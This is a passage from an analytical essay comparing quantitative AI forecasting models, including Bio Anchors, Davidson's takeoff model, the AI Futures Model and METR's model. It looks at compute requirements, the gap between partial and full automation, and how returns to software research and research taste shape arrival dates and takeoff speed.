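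In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander argues that the error in Bio Anchors was its forecast of compute growth, not the brain comparisons that critics attacked most. He draws on a review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with data collected by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved to 2030. Alexander adds that the choice of anchor matters less than it seems, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. A forecaster who kept only the anchor for a human brain working on tasks of hours to days would get almost the same date.

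This counts in favour of the method, but it doesn't confirm the compute requirement. Nobody has reached full automation, so the new date is also a forecast, and Alexander favours it because it matches what most forecasters now expect. Faster growth does make the forecast less sensitive to errors in the requirement. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or about 0.56 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a requirement that is five OOMs too high delays the forecast date by nine years. At 10.7-fold a year, or just over one OOM, the same error delays it by about five years.

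### Estimating the requirement from measured abilities

The AI Futures Model estimates its requirement by extending the trend in time horizons to the horizon an Automated Coder would need, instead of using brain comparisons. This requirement is for replacing programmers, so it is lower than Davidson's requirement for automating all cognitive work.

Nobody knows how long a horizon is needed. Kokotajlo asks whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those options differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, which would take more than three years if the horizon keeps doubling every four months, as it has recently. The shape of the trend matters even more. According to Kwa, the parameter that controls whether doublings get easier as horizons lengthen could move the arrival of the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to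 2049.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the requirement, to rely less on this one trend. Its forecasters give the most weight to the one that uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In its simplest version, (uplift − 1) grows exponentially until uplift reaches the level an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a twofold speedup now, a five-month doubling time for (uplift − 1), and a 20-fold speedup at the Automated Coder. (Uplift − 1) therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

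The full version uses the AI Futures Model's equation for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The forecasters set today's uplift and its growth rate, and the equation then gives the effective compute at which AI alone would be worth more to a company than its programmers. The other new method extends the relationship between AI capabilities and the leading developer's revenue to a revenue that seems right for a company with an Automated Coder.

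All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the forecasters chose the inputs to each method, and admit they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Today's uplift is also hard to measure. A METR study found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey of Anthropic staff, the average uplift was fourfold.

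If the Automated Coder requires more compute, it arrives later, but the takeoff that follows isn't necessarily longer. The second stage of the AI Futures Model goes faster if AI already has good research taste when the Automated Coder arrives. If taste kept improving with effective compute while AI struggled with the hardest coding tasks, taste would be better by the time the Automated Coder arrived, and takeoff would be shorter. If the same difficulties held back both coding and taste, takeoff would be longer. The project's forecasters lean towards the second possibility. They assume that coding and taste tend to improve at related speeds, and one of them, Brendan Halstead, treats early signs of human-level taste as evidence that human-level coding is closer too.

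### Can one number account for missing ideas and data?

All these estimates assume that some amount of compute would be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such forecasts, objected that AI might need a new paradigm, which no amount of extra compute could replace. He expected researchers to find one before the 2050s, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late. In an online discussion of Davidson's work, Trent Kannegieter similarly doubted that 2020 algorithms could ever reach human-level AI, and thought the field was still a major breakthrough or two away from solving abstract reasoning.

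The definition of the compute requirement partly answers this objection, because it counts each new idea as a reduction in the compute that training needs. Forecasters who think that no amount of compute would have been enough can put some probability on that outcome, as Bio Anchors does. But the definition makes the requirement very hard to test, because nobody will ever train a system on 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. It also assumes that ideas arrive smoothly. Davidson gives about a 6% chance to a jump near the human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, which could make takeoff fast even across a wide gap.

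The record since 2020 has so far supported the forecasters. Alexander finds that compute and steady improvements to algorithms have driven most of the progress, and that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described has happened. The closest candidate is the jump in time horizons around 2024, when developers began to let models use more compute to think while answering, but Alexander considers it too small to count. However, the objection concerns the progress that remains, which this record does not cover.

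In his reply, Kokotajlo treats two limitations of current AI as serious, its difficulty learning continually while it works and its need for large amounts of data, but he doubts that AI has to overcome either one before it can speed up research dramatically. Developers could, for instance, let AI learn from every deployed copy at once, which might make up for learning slowly from each example. Once AI is doing most of the research, he expects the ideas needed to overcome these limitations to follow soon after. If he's right, the compute needed to automate AI research matters more for both forecasts than the compute needed to automate everything with 2020 methods. His argument fails if AI needs those ideas to do the research in the first place.

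If a missing idea does hold AI back, the usual relationship could reverse, so that a later arrival goes with a faster takeoff. Developers would keep building data centres in the meantime, and Kokotajlo suspects that late takeoffs will be fast partly because of that build-up of compute.

Developers can't always buy data in proportion to compute. Davidson says that takeoff could be slower or faster than his model predicts, depending on how quickly developers can produce more data. If a shortage appeared only after the 20% mark, a low compute requirement would no longer imply a short takeoff. AI might automate the tasks for which examples are plentiful, then stall on the rest for years while developers collected or created the data, even though they had all the compute they needed. The low requirement would still limit the compute gap, but developers could take a long time to cross even a narrow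 one.

The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly because of possible data bottlenecks and unknown errors in the model. By August 2026 the project called the idea that a single figure for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". It now displays its results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. In its model, though, each tenfold increase in effective compute still adds a fixed number of points to that index, so the requirement for full automation is still a single number, now measured in index points.

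## Does a wide gap between partial and full automation delay full automation?

Whether a wider gap delays 100%-AI depends on which end of the gap the forecaster holds fixed. If the forecaster fixes the compute needed for 100%-AI, a wider gap makes 100%-AI arrive earlier, as in the earlier illustration with feedback from automation, so the gap is an opposite-direction parameter. If the forecaster instead fixes what AI can do today, a wider gap delays every later milestone, including 100%-AI, so the gap is a same-direction parameter.

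In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson tried different settings of the Full Takeoff Model and found that if the difficulty of 100%-AI stays the same, making takeoff two years shorter delays 100%-AI by three years. This means 20%-AI arrives five years later.

The same illustration reproduces this trade-off if AI speeds up progress somewhat more. Davidson's simulations suggest that AI's own work cuts the time needed to cross the gap by a factor of about 2.5, so in the next table the speed rises from 0.5 to 1.25 OOMs a year at the 20% mark, instead of doubling to 1.

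| | Gap (OOMs) | Years until 20%-AI | Takeoff (years) | Years until 100%-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 4 | 15 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Wider gap, same compute for 100%-AI | 6.5 | 10 | 5.2 | 15.2 |
| Wider gap, same compute for 20%-AI | 6.5 | 15 | 5.2 | 20.2 |

With the compute for 100%-AI fixed, the narrower gap shortens takeoff by two years but delays 100%-AI by three, which is Davidson's rule. Each OOM added to the gap brings 100%-AI forward by 1.2 years, because AI is already helping and the OOM takes 0.8 years to cross instead of two. If progress slowed after 20%-AI, perhaps because developers could no longer raise the largest run's share of the world's chips, a wider gap would delay 100%-AI even with its compute requirement fixed.

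In the last row, the same widening delays 100%-AI by two years, because the 20% mark stays fixed and the extra 2.5 OOMs come after it.

The benefit from early automation also depends on which tasks AI can do early. AI that can do bookkeeping but not research raises GDP, and so training budgets, but doesn't directly improve algorithms. Davidson guesses that by the time of 20%-AI, AI will have automated between 20% and 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which would speed up that research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments on Davidson's draft, gives reasons why research might be automated early: computers can sometimes check code automatically, benchmarks make progress measurable, and the work needs little physical equipment. On the other hand, research seems to need deep understanding and creativity.

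The same reviewer complained that the link between a narrow gap and a late arrival is counter-intuitive and keeps reappearing, and asked Davidson to flag it each time. The link can easily mislead a reader of his sensitivity tests, because Davidson labels an input "aggressive" if it makes takeoff faster. The aggressive value for the gap is therefore a narrow one, which gives a later date for 100%-AI.

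### Fixing today's level of automation

METR's eight-parameter model, by Thomas Kwa, starts from the near end. Kwa estimates what share of AI research tasks AI could already do in January 2026, then asks how quickly that share rises with effective compute. He uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again as it nears 100%:

f = σ(v × (ln E − ln E₅₀)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

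Here f is the automated share of research tasks, E is the effective compute of the best AI, and E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter v is the *automation velocity*, which sets how much extra automation each gain in effective compute brings. The formula is easier to use when rearranged:

f / (1 − f) = (E / E₅₀)ᵛ

The left side is the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. It's 1 when AI can do half the tasks and 99 when AI can do 99% of them. Going from 50% to 99% therefore requires multiplying effective compute by 99 to the power 1/v. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2.

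- At 1/v = 1.5, the growth needed is 99¹·⁵, or about 1,000-fold (3.0 OOMs).
- At 1/v = 4.2, it is 99⁴·², or about 240 million-fold (8.4 OOMs).

Kwa puts growth in early 2026 at fivefold a year for software efficiency and 2.6-fold for compute, a combined 13-fold, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude. If that pace held, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 2.7 years at the fast end of his range and 7.5 years at the slow end.

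He chose the logistic curve partly because, once AI does most of the research, each further gain in effective compute automates a constant fraction of the work people still do. He admits that his parameter values are educated guesses, based on other models and on asking people. David Rein, one of the people he names, would start the range for 1/v at 2.1, which means that going from 50% to 99% automation takes at least 4.2 OOMs of growth in effective compute.

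Kwa samples the share of research tasks that AI can do today (25% to 50%) independently of the velocity v. A lower v therefore doesn't change today's share, but it lengthens the time to reach every higher share. The next table is for a case where AI can do a third of research tasks today and effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year.

| 1/v | Growth in effective compute to reach 50% | Growth to reach 99% | Years until 50% | Years until 99% | Years from 50% to 99% |
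|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.8-fold | 2,800-fold | 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 4.2 | 18-fold | 4 billion-fold | 1.1 | 8.7 | 7.5 |

Slow automation delays the 50% mark and delays the 99% mark by much more, so the time between them grows. The years in the table overstate the difference, because in Kwa's full model, research speeds up as people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. His median year for 99% automation stays before 2036 unless 1/v is above 3.6. Even so, his date is most sensitive to 1/v and beta (the rate at which software gains get harder).

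Neither Davidson nor Kwa compares the two approaches, so the comparison here is inferred from their equations. It treats 1/v as the counterpart of Davidson's effective FLOP gap, which is only roughly right because Kwa counts AI research tasks, Davidson counts tasks across the whole economy, and Kwa's curve never reaches 100%. If the gap is measured from 20% to 99% automation instead, Kwa's range for 1/v implies 3.9 to 10.9 OOMs, which puts Davidson's best guess of four OOMs at the narrow end.

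Which end of the automation curve a forecaster fixes depends partly on what they know. Davidson estimated that in 2023 AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. That left the rest of the curve almost unconstrained, but comparisons with the brain gave an estimate of the full-automation end. By 2026 Kwa could start from a substantial share, though only of AI research, and didn't need the brain comparisons.

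A forecaster who fixes both the share of research tasks AI can do today and the effective compute needed for 99% automation can't also vary the gap freely, because two points determine Kwa's curve. Suppose a forecaster believes that 99% automation needs six OOMs more effective compute than AI has today. If 1/v is 1.5, that belief implies that AI can do only 1% of research tasks now, and if 1/v is 4.2, it implies 79%. Only values of 1/v between about 2.4 and 3.0 fit Kwa's estimate that today's share is 25% to 50%. Davidson's rule for redrawing samples imposes a weaker constraint of the same kind.

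Better measurements could narrow the range for v directly. Kwa suggests repeating studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, testing older models on the work people now give to newer ones, and counting how many things get automated each year.

### How wide is the gap?

Davidson explains the gap with a picture from Hans Moravec, in which tasks form a landscape and AI capability is a rising tide. Arithmetic and chess are already under water, and art and science are on high ground. The effective FLOP gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering a fifth of the land, measured by economic value, to covering all of it. Nobody has measured the landscape, so Davidson's range of one to eight OOMs comes from indirect evidence, and the low and high estimates come from different kinds of it.

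The low estimates of the gap come from comparing human and chimpanzee brains. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do a fifth of human cognitive work even if evolution had shaped them for it. If so, tripling the size of a model might be enough to cross the gap. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule for training language models efficiently, tripling a model's size also means tripling its training data, which takes about ten times the compute, so the gap would be one order of magnitude. It could be narrower still, because humans have only one to two times as long to learn as chimpanzees, which is less than the threefold increase in the model's data.

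Differences between people point the same way. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolates this, "heroically" as he puts it, to about 120 extra points for a brain ten times larger, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times larger needs 100 times the compute, so the gap would be two OOMs. The reviewer objected to using that rule here. Species with larger brains do seem to learn for longer. For example, cats reach one stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist at about two weeks, and humans reach it at about eight months. But the reviewer knew of no evidence that people with larger brains learn from more data than other people. Without the extra data, this estimate falls to one OOM.

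Both comparisons put intelligence on a single scale, which describes AI poorly. Computers already beat people at tasks that reward memory, speed, or unlimited practice, and do badly at others. AI has an advantage where training examples are plentiful, where checking an answer is easier than producing it, and where mistakes do little harm. It could therefore automate a fifth of the economy long before it could automate the rest. Davidson gives a historical parallel in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and we may since have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of that time, using methods that are far from able to automate all of them.

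Evidence from AI systems suggests a wider gap. Extrapolating from successive GPT models suggests that some language benchmarks will take about four orders of magnitude less training compute to solve than others. Tasks in the economy vary much more than language benchmarks do, so Davidson expects the true gap to be larger. Having used both GPT-2 and GPT-3, he guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size. GPT-3 took about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, so two more such increases would be about five orders of magnitude.

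The type of training matters too. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned the video game StarCraft II partly by trial and error, has about as many parameters as OpenAI's first GPT model but took about four OOMs more compute to train. The reviewer notes that if language-model training is enough for the easiest fifth of tasks but the hardest tasks need training like AlphaStar's, this extra compute might add to the four OOMs between easy and hard language tasks, making the total gap more than eight OOMs.

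Davidson weighs these arguments and settles on a gap of four OOMs. He thinks a gap of less than about two would conflict with how AI improves with training compute, and one of much more than five would conflict with the brain evidence. The slides in *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* divide the arguments into those for one to two OOMs and those for four to eight, with a median of three to four.

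The reviewer thinks it makes no sense to average these estimates, because several are only lower bounds. Comparisons between brains leave out AI's unevenness, so they give only a minimum size for the gap, as does the spread between language benchmarks. If one source implies a gap of at least one OOM and another at least four, the gap is at least four. The reviewer would also give little weight to how long AI took to go from beginner to champion in a single game such as Go, because the gap concerns differences between tasks. On this view, Davidson's estimate of the gap is probably too narrow, and if his model is otherwise right, takeoff will be slower than he predicts.

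That argument is a strong objection to the averaging, but it doesn't quite establish a minimum of four OOMs. The reviewer measures the gap from the easiest economically useful task to the hardest, whereas Davidson measures it from the 20% mark, where takeoff begins. Some of the spread between easy and hard benchmarks could lie below that mark.

Davidson also counts practical obstacles to partial automation as a reason for a narrower gap. Tasks within a job are hard to separate, and firms usually take decades to reorganise work around a new technology. If AI has to fit into existing jobs with little reorganisation, AI good enough to do a fifth of someone's work may be nearly good enough to do all of it. The reviewer accepts that delays in adopting AI would shorten takeoff, as a narrow gap does, but doubts that the two are interchangeable. A narrow gap in the model means that 20%-AI needs more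 compute, while a delay means that capable AI exists but firms aren't using it yet. In scenarios where software improves explosively, a delay that never shrinks to zero would stop the explosion, but a narrower gap wouldn't.

### The tasks below the 20% mark

Forecasters who use the Full Takeoff Model set the compute requirement for 100%-AI and the size of the gap, and the code calculates the compute needed for every other share of tasks. A critic who read the code found that widening the gap while holding the 20% mark fixed lowers the compute needed for the easiest tasks.

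The code divides the gap between the 20% mark and the requirement for 100%-AI into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. The 5% mark is 9.5 steps below the 100%-AI requirement, and automation begins 10.5 steps below it. The steps below 20% are the same size, so widening the gap also stretches the part of the curve below 20%. The table gives the requirements as powers of ten, so 32 means 10³² FLOP.

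| Share of tasks | Steps below the requirement for 100%-AI | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 7 OOMs, same compute for 20%-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 36 | 39 |
| 50% | 4 | 33.7 | 35 |
| 20% | 7 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 30.6 | 29.5 |
| Start of automation | 10.5 | 30 | 28.5 |

Someone who decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute, and changes no other assumption, therefore also lowers the compute the model assumes for the easiest tasks. This has a large effect because Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, spending on chip research grows by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the largest training run's share of the world's chips triples each year until it reaches a limit. In the table's example, the compute needed to reach the 6% mark falls to about a tenth of its previous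 level, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier.

The wake-up can come sooner even when the 20% mark gets harder to reach. Under the settings Kokotajlo suggested in 2023, full automation requires 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the gap is two OOMs, so 20%-AI needs 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Raising the requirement to 10³³ FLOP and the gap to five OOMs raises the 20% mark to 10²⁸ FLOP. But it lowers the 5% mark from about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to less than 2 × 10²⁶, so the wake-up comes sooner.

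To measure how much this matters, the critic rewrote the curve so that the requirement for each automation level below 20% is a constant fraction of the 20% requirement, then compared the two versions in two scenarios where 20%-AI needs 10³² FLOP.

| Scenario | Result | Davidson's curve | Critic's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute | Date of 20%-AI | Earlier | Unchanged |
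| | Takeoff | 8.6 years | 11 years |
| A clever trick takes AI from 20% to 100% with almost no extra compute | Investors wake up | 3 years later | Unchanged |
| | Date of 100%-AI | Just over 1 year earlier | 3.4 years earlier |
| | Takeoff | Just over 9 months | About a month longer than with Davidson's curve |

In the scenario with the clever trick, the gap nearly disappears, takeoff becomes very short, and 100%-AI arrives earlier on either curve. Davidson's rule predicts a later arrival, but it holds the requirement for 100%-AI fixed, and the trick lowers that requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³² FLOP. When the compute for 20%-AI is held fixed instead, his model also gives a shorter takeoff and an earlier arrival. His curve only weakens this effect, because it raises the compute needed for the easiest tasks and so delays investment.

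Davidson, who commented on the critique before its publication, answers the complaint about the curve by arguing that how closely tasks are bunched above the 20% mark is some evidence of how closely they are bunched below it. A forecaster who learns that the hard tasks are more spread out than expected might then reasonably spread out the easy ones too. The critic accepts that the rewritten curve can't represent this link, and offers the curve only to expose the assumption.

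The code sets the distance from the start of automation to the 20% mark at exactly half the gap, although Davidson has said he expects the distance from 1% to 20% to be about as large as the gap or larger. His reasoning supports some connection between the two parts of the curve, but not this specific one. Someone who expects a wide gap only because of the hardest tasks, for example because those tasks need long training episodes, has reason to distrust the earlier wake-up that a wide gap produces in the code.

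### When the same cause slows takeoff and delays arrival

Davidson presents the trade-off between takeoff and arrival as a lesson even for people who reject his framework. The critic doesn't dispute that it follows from the model's equations, but objects that in the real world, whatever makes takeoff slow might also make AI arrive late for reasons unrelated to the training requirement. The trade-off holds there only if, for a given difficulty of 100%-AI, the causes of slow takeoff are independent of the causes of late arrival, and Davidson doesn't argue that they are.

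Bottlenecks may both widen the gap and reduce how much partial automation speeds up research. Suppose AI can do a fifth of all tasks but struggles with the next fifth because firms can't easily fit it into their work. The gap is then wider, and AI's output on the tasks it has mastered may not make up for the shortage of people on the others.

Three changes to Davidson's best-guess settings reverse his rule in the Full Takeoff Model. The first widens the gap from four OOMs to seven. The second makes AI's work on some research tasks a poorer substitute for people's work on others. The substitution parameter falls from −0.5 to −1.25, which cuts the maximum gain from automating half of research from eightfold to about 3.5-fold. The third removes AI's ability to make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, because firms might not pay for AI that is so expensive to run. The requirement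 for 100%-AI stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, but takeoff becomes slower and AI arrives later.

In the simple formulas, widening the gap from 4 to 6.5 OOMs while holding the compute for 100%-AI fixed brings arrival forward from 18.2 years to 15.2, assuming progress is 2.5 times as fast after the 20% mark. If a bottleneck also reduces that speedup to 1.25, takeoff lasts 10.4 years and 100%-AI arrives after 20.4. The wider gap delays 100%-AI only if the speedup is below about 1.6.

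The trade-off still holds when only the gap changes. But the conclusion a forecaster can draw from learning that takeoff will be slow depends on why it will be slow, and a simulation reflects that only if its author has linked the gap to the other inputs. None of the three correlations that Davidson calls most important connects a wide gap to severe bottlenecks.

Investment is another possible shared cause. A shortage of good data could hold AI up after it has automated the easy tasks, and disappointed investors might then cut their spending. Takeoff would be slow and full automation would arrive late, even if the training requirement were modest. The Full Takeoff Model can't produce this sequence, because its investment rises on a schedule once AI passes the 6% mark. Responding to other objections to his report, Davidson called the lack of an explicit account of firms' incentives to invest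 "a significant weakness". He was less worried about delays in moving people to new work after AI takes over their tasks. He agreed that these would slow takeoff, but mostly in the wider economy. Most of the acceleration comes from AI research, where he doesn't expect AI to take over whole jobs.

New kinds of work could also link the two forecasts. Davidson's 100% mark covers the tasks that existed when he wrote, and automation tends to create others. He suggests that users who expect many new tasks should raise the training requirement to cover them and assume stronger bottlenecks. The critic replies that the requirement, and therefore the gap, would then depend on the date. If takeoff is fast and early, the economy has little time to invent work that AI can't do, so the original requirement is about right. In a slow takeoff, people may keep finding such work, and each new task would delay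 full automation further.

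## How do returns to software research affect both forecasts?

Returns to software research measure how much more efficient AI software becomes for a given amount of extra research. High returns bring the arrival date forward because developers improve their software faster. They also shorten takeoff because AI that has taken over the research can keep speeding it up. The effect on takeoff is much larger. Across the range of returns that forecasters consider plausible, the arrival date moves by a few years, while progress after full automation can range from a takeoff within months to a gradual slowdown.

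### The research equation

The AI Futures Model and METR's eight-parameter model both describe software progress with an equation from growth economics:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R

Here S is software efficiency, R is the current research effort going into it, and dS/dt is how fast S rises. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, R ÷ S^β. If β is zero, constant effort produces a constant growth rate. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once software is four times as efficient, because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

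Collecting the S terms on one side and integrating over time shows that S^β rises in proportion to cumulative research effort. Doubling cumulative effort therefore multiplies S by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings, so r = 1/β. If β is 0.5, each doubling of cumulative research yields two doublings of efficiency.

Once AI does all the research, progress can speed up without any new chips. If doubling software efficiency, S, lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then research effort is proportional to S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − β). Growth accelerates if β is below 1, or equivalently if r = 1/β is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. With r = 0.8, each takes 19% longer, so progress slows.

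Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a more general version in which effort R counts as R^λ. A λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. In this version r = λ/β, and the condition for acceleration is still r > 1. They also note that the equation holds only if a smarter workforce is worth proportionally more workers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". The equation needs this assumption because forecasts usually track how efficiently developers can *train* AI, and progress there gives them smarter systems, not more of them. The same chips run more copies only when the software needs less compute to run.

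### Before full automation: the date

In METR's model, Thomas Kwa directly sets software efficiency to grow fivefold a year in January 2026, whatever the value of β. This means β affects the date only by changing the growth rate after that.

Research effort in this model is labour to the power α times compute to the power ζ. The middle of Kwa's ranges gives an α of about 0.21 and a ζ of about 0.69. Kwa assumes that staff doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold each year until 2029, so research effort grows about 2.2-fold a year even without automation. The yearly growth factor of software then approaches 2.2 to the power 1/β. The table gives this factor for three values of β in Kwa's range of 0.3 to 1, assuming no automation and that staff and compute keep growing at these rates.

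| β | r (1/β) | Yearly software growth drifts towards | Years for software to become 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 15-fold | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5-fold | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.2-fold | 7.7 |

The date in Kwa's full simulation moves less than this. His median year for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and it moves only to 2034 if β is 0.9. The shift is small because effective compute also includes physical compute, which keeps growing regardless of software progress, and because automation makes up for some of the lost speed. The date moves past 2036 only if β is high and automation is slow.

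β also limits how much partial automation helps. Suppose AI permanently doubles research effort. Software grows twice as fast at first, but it reaches the harder improvements sooner and its growth falls back towards the old rate. In the end it is 2^(1/β) times as efficient as it would have been, which is fourfold if β is 0.5 and twofold if β is 1. When effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Kwa estimates for early 2026, a fourfold gain brings later milestones forward by only about six months.

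The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* left out diminishing returns to software research. It implicitly set β to zero, so doubling research speed permanently doubled the growth rate of software. On that assumption, a developer six orders of magnitude from a milestone would reach it in 3.3 years instead of 5.4. When the AI Futures Project later compared this model with its successor at median settings, the forecast date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes about two of those five years to diminishing returns and to smaller estimates of how much early AI helps with research. Another year comes from counting experiment compute as an input to research, which the older model left out.

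### After full automation: research taste

In the AI Futures Model, compute for experiments is the main bottleneck once the Automated Coder arrives, so further gains have to come mainly from better research taste rather than from running more copies on the same chips.

The project therefore defines a *taste-only singularity*, in which better research taste accelerates progress by itself. After AI has fully automated AI research, each doubling of AI's speedup of research takes less time than the last, with no additional compute or coding. Whether this happens depends on β and on the *taste slope*, m, the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute.

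With compute fixed, effective compute grows at the same rate as software, so taste is proportional to S^m. Research effort rises in proportion to taste, so the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m − β). Growth accelerates if m is greater than β, that is, if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. The earlier example, in which doubling software efficiency doubled the number of AI researchers, is the special case m = 1.

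The ratio of successive doubling times follows from the same formula. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before. Doubling taste, and with it the speedup, takes 1/m doublings of software. Over that many doublings, the ratio compounds to:

2^(β/m − 1)

At the project's December 2025 median values, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, each doubling of the speedup would take about 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. This is close to the threshold, because doubling the speedup once takes about four doublings of software, and each of those takes only 5% longer than the one before. The slowdown would disappear if taste improved 27% faster with effective compute.

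The *AI 2027* model was much more aggressive, with r values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, so each doubling took 64% to 78% as long as the last. Reaching a ratio of 0.7 with the newer β would require a taste slope about 2.6 times its median. The project attributes most of the difference between the two models to its estimate of how quickly taste improves. For the newer estimate, its forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures.

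A small change in the ratio makes a large difference to takeoff speed. The table shows how long five and ten doublings of the speedup would take, as multiples of the time for the first doubling.

| Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as long | 7.4 | 26 |
| As long | 5 | 10 |
| 0.7 times as long | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 times as long | 1.9 | 2.0 |

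With a first doubling of six months, ten doublings would take 13 years if each took 1.2 times as long as the one before, and about a year and a half if each took 0.7 times as long. The model gives shorter takeoffs than this at the slow end, because compute keeps growing and better coding still helps a little. Its fastest takeoffs are somewhat slower than this, because progress slows as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

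Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the December 2025 simulations, which used Eli Lifland's parameters. In the model's fastest takeoffs, AI goes from the Superhuman AI Researcher to ASI in a few months. In the slowest, progress fizzles out and AI reaches ASI only after developers add more compute.

In the model's sensitivity analysis, the time from the Automated Coder to ASI depends heavily on the taste slope. Several other inputs can also stretch this time beyond six and a half years, including the speed of software progress in 2024 and how much better the top human researchers' taste is than the median researcher's. The date of the Automated Coder depends mostly on other inputs, such as how the trend in time horizons continues.

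The taste slope has little effect on the date because AI adds nothing to a company's taste until it is better than some of the company's researchers. At first it replaces only the weakest ones, so average taste rises slowly. β, by contrast, affects progress throughout. With the taste slope at its median, lowering β from 0.315 to 0.2 speeds up software progress before the Automated Coder and also cuts the ratio from 1.2 to 0.87, which turns a fading takeoff into an accelerating one. Uncertainty about β therefore makes early dates correlate with fast takeoffs. Uncertainty about the taste slope mostly widens the range of takeoff speeds, which weakens the correlation, unless the forecaster has assumed that coding and taste improve at related speeds.

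### How scarce experiment compute weakens the link

A low β doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. Research also needs compute for experiments, and AI can multiply its own labour much faster than companies can build data centres.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. A common assumption is the *Cobb–Douglas* form, in which effort equals labour to the power α times compute to the power 1 − α. Every doubling of labour then multiplies effort by 2^α, however scarce compute is. If AI labour grows in step with software and compute is fixed, r falls from 1/β to α/β. With β at 0.5, r is 2 if effort depends only on labour (α = 1), but 0.8 if α is 0.4, so takeoff accelerates in the first case and fades in the second. This β still brings the arrival date forward in both cases, because compute is growing in the years before full automation.

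In METR's model, once AI does most research tasks, effective labour rises roughly in proportion to S^v, where v is the automation velocity. Software growth on fixed compute is then proportional to S^(αv − β). Within Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the exponent is always negative and growth slows unless staff or compute keep increasing. A lower β within these ranges makes 99% automation arrive sooner, but it can't produce a software explosion on fixed compute. The model leaves out superhuman taste.

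The AI Futures Model treats labour and compute as slight complements, so adding more of one without the other helps less and less. Even unlimited coding labour can therefore speed up research only up to a limit. The forecasters are very unsure of that limit, and their 90% interval for it runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 201.

Kwa uses the Cobb–Douglas form instead. Lifland objected that under this form unlimited compute would give unlimited progress even with a fixed staff, which he finds implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible, and thinks the choice of form matters little for dates because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models. The choice matters most in his fastest simulations, where that ratio changes most.

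There is little evidence to settle this. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%, which implies that research effort rises with compute to the power of about 0.22. In the middle of Kwa's range, the power is about 0.69, and the same cut would slow research by about 80%. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how easily one substitutes for the other, but their results were inconclusive.

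According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments need compute in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, more efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might get better at it.

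### Estimates of r from past research

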